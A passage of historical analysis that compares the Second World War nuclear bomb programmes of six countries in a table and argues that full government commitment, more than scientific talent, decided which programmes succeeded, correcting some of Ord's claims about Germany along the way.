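| France, 1939–40 | Leading team on chain reactions | High once war began | Small | Little | Good | Ended by defeat |
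| Britain, 1940–43 | Strong, with émigrés | High | Little spare industry | Little | Good | Joined the American project |
| Soviet Union, 1942 to August 1945 | Strong | High among a few scientists, low among leaders | Very small, little uranium | Excellent, through spies | Poor until late 1944 | Laboratory research |
| Soviet Union, August 1945 to 1949 | Largely the same physicists | Very high | Hundreds of thousands of people | Excellent | Direct | Bomb in August 1949 |
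| Japan, 1941–45 | Good | Desperate war, doubtful scientists | Very small | Little | Through officers who understood little | Laboratory research |
| Germany, 1939–45 | Strong but depleted | Low | Small | Little | Good, but little used | No working pile |
| United States, 1942–45 | Strong, with émigrés | High | About $2 billion | Little | Direct | Bombs in July and August 1945 |

Only the American and Soviet governments committed industry to a bomb on a huge scale, and both had one within about four years of doing so. Scientists who felt the urgency achieved little unless they convinced a government. Frisch and Peierls convinced the British government through the MAUD committee. Flerov knew similar physics and had similar fears, but his letters changed little. In Japan the armed forces were interested but the scientists were doubtful, and nobody asked for the kind of effort a bomb required.

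Ord puts more weight on talent in the German case. He says Germany spent more on the V-2 than the United States did on the Manhattan Project, so he thinks it had enough industry and that its main obstacle may have been a relative lack of exceptional scientists. But at the 1940 exchange rate the V-2 cost about 800 million dollars, less than half as much as the Manhattan Project. Ord also writes that the Germans first tried a lattice of uranium instead of layers in February 1945, but Diebner had been experimenting with uranium cubes well before that. These errors make German scientists look weaker and German industry look stronger than they were.

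The comparison is also limited because the six projects were not independent trials. Britain gave its results to the Americans, the French physicists took their heavy water to Britain, and the Soviet Union stole from both Allied programmes. The table lists about as many possible causes as countries, and several of the causes tend to occur together. For example, the two governments that committed themselves fully, the American and the Soviet, also ruled very large countries. The Soviet government committed itself fully only after the United States had shown that a bomb would work.

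No country with weak physicists attempted a full-scale project, so these cases cannot show how much talent a determined government could have done without. They are more useful for ruling out explanations, because one clear counterexample is enough. Before August 1945 the Soviet Union had able physicists, was fighting for survival and knew its rivals' work in detail, yet its project was about the size of Germany's.
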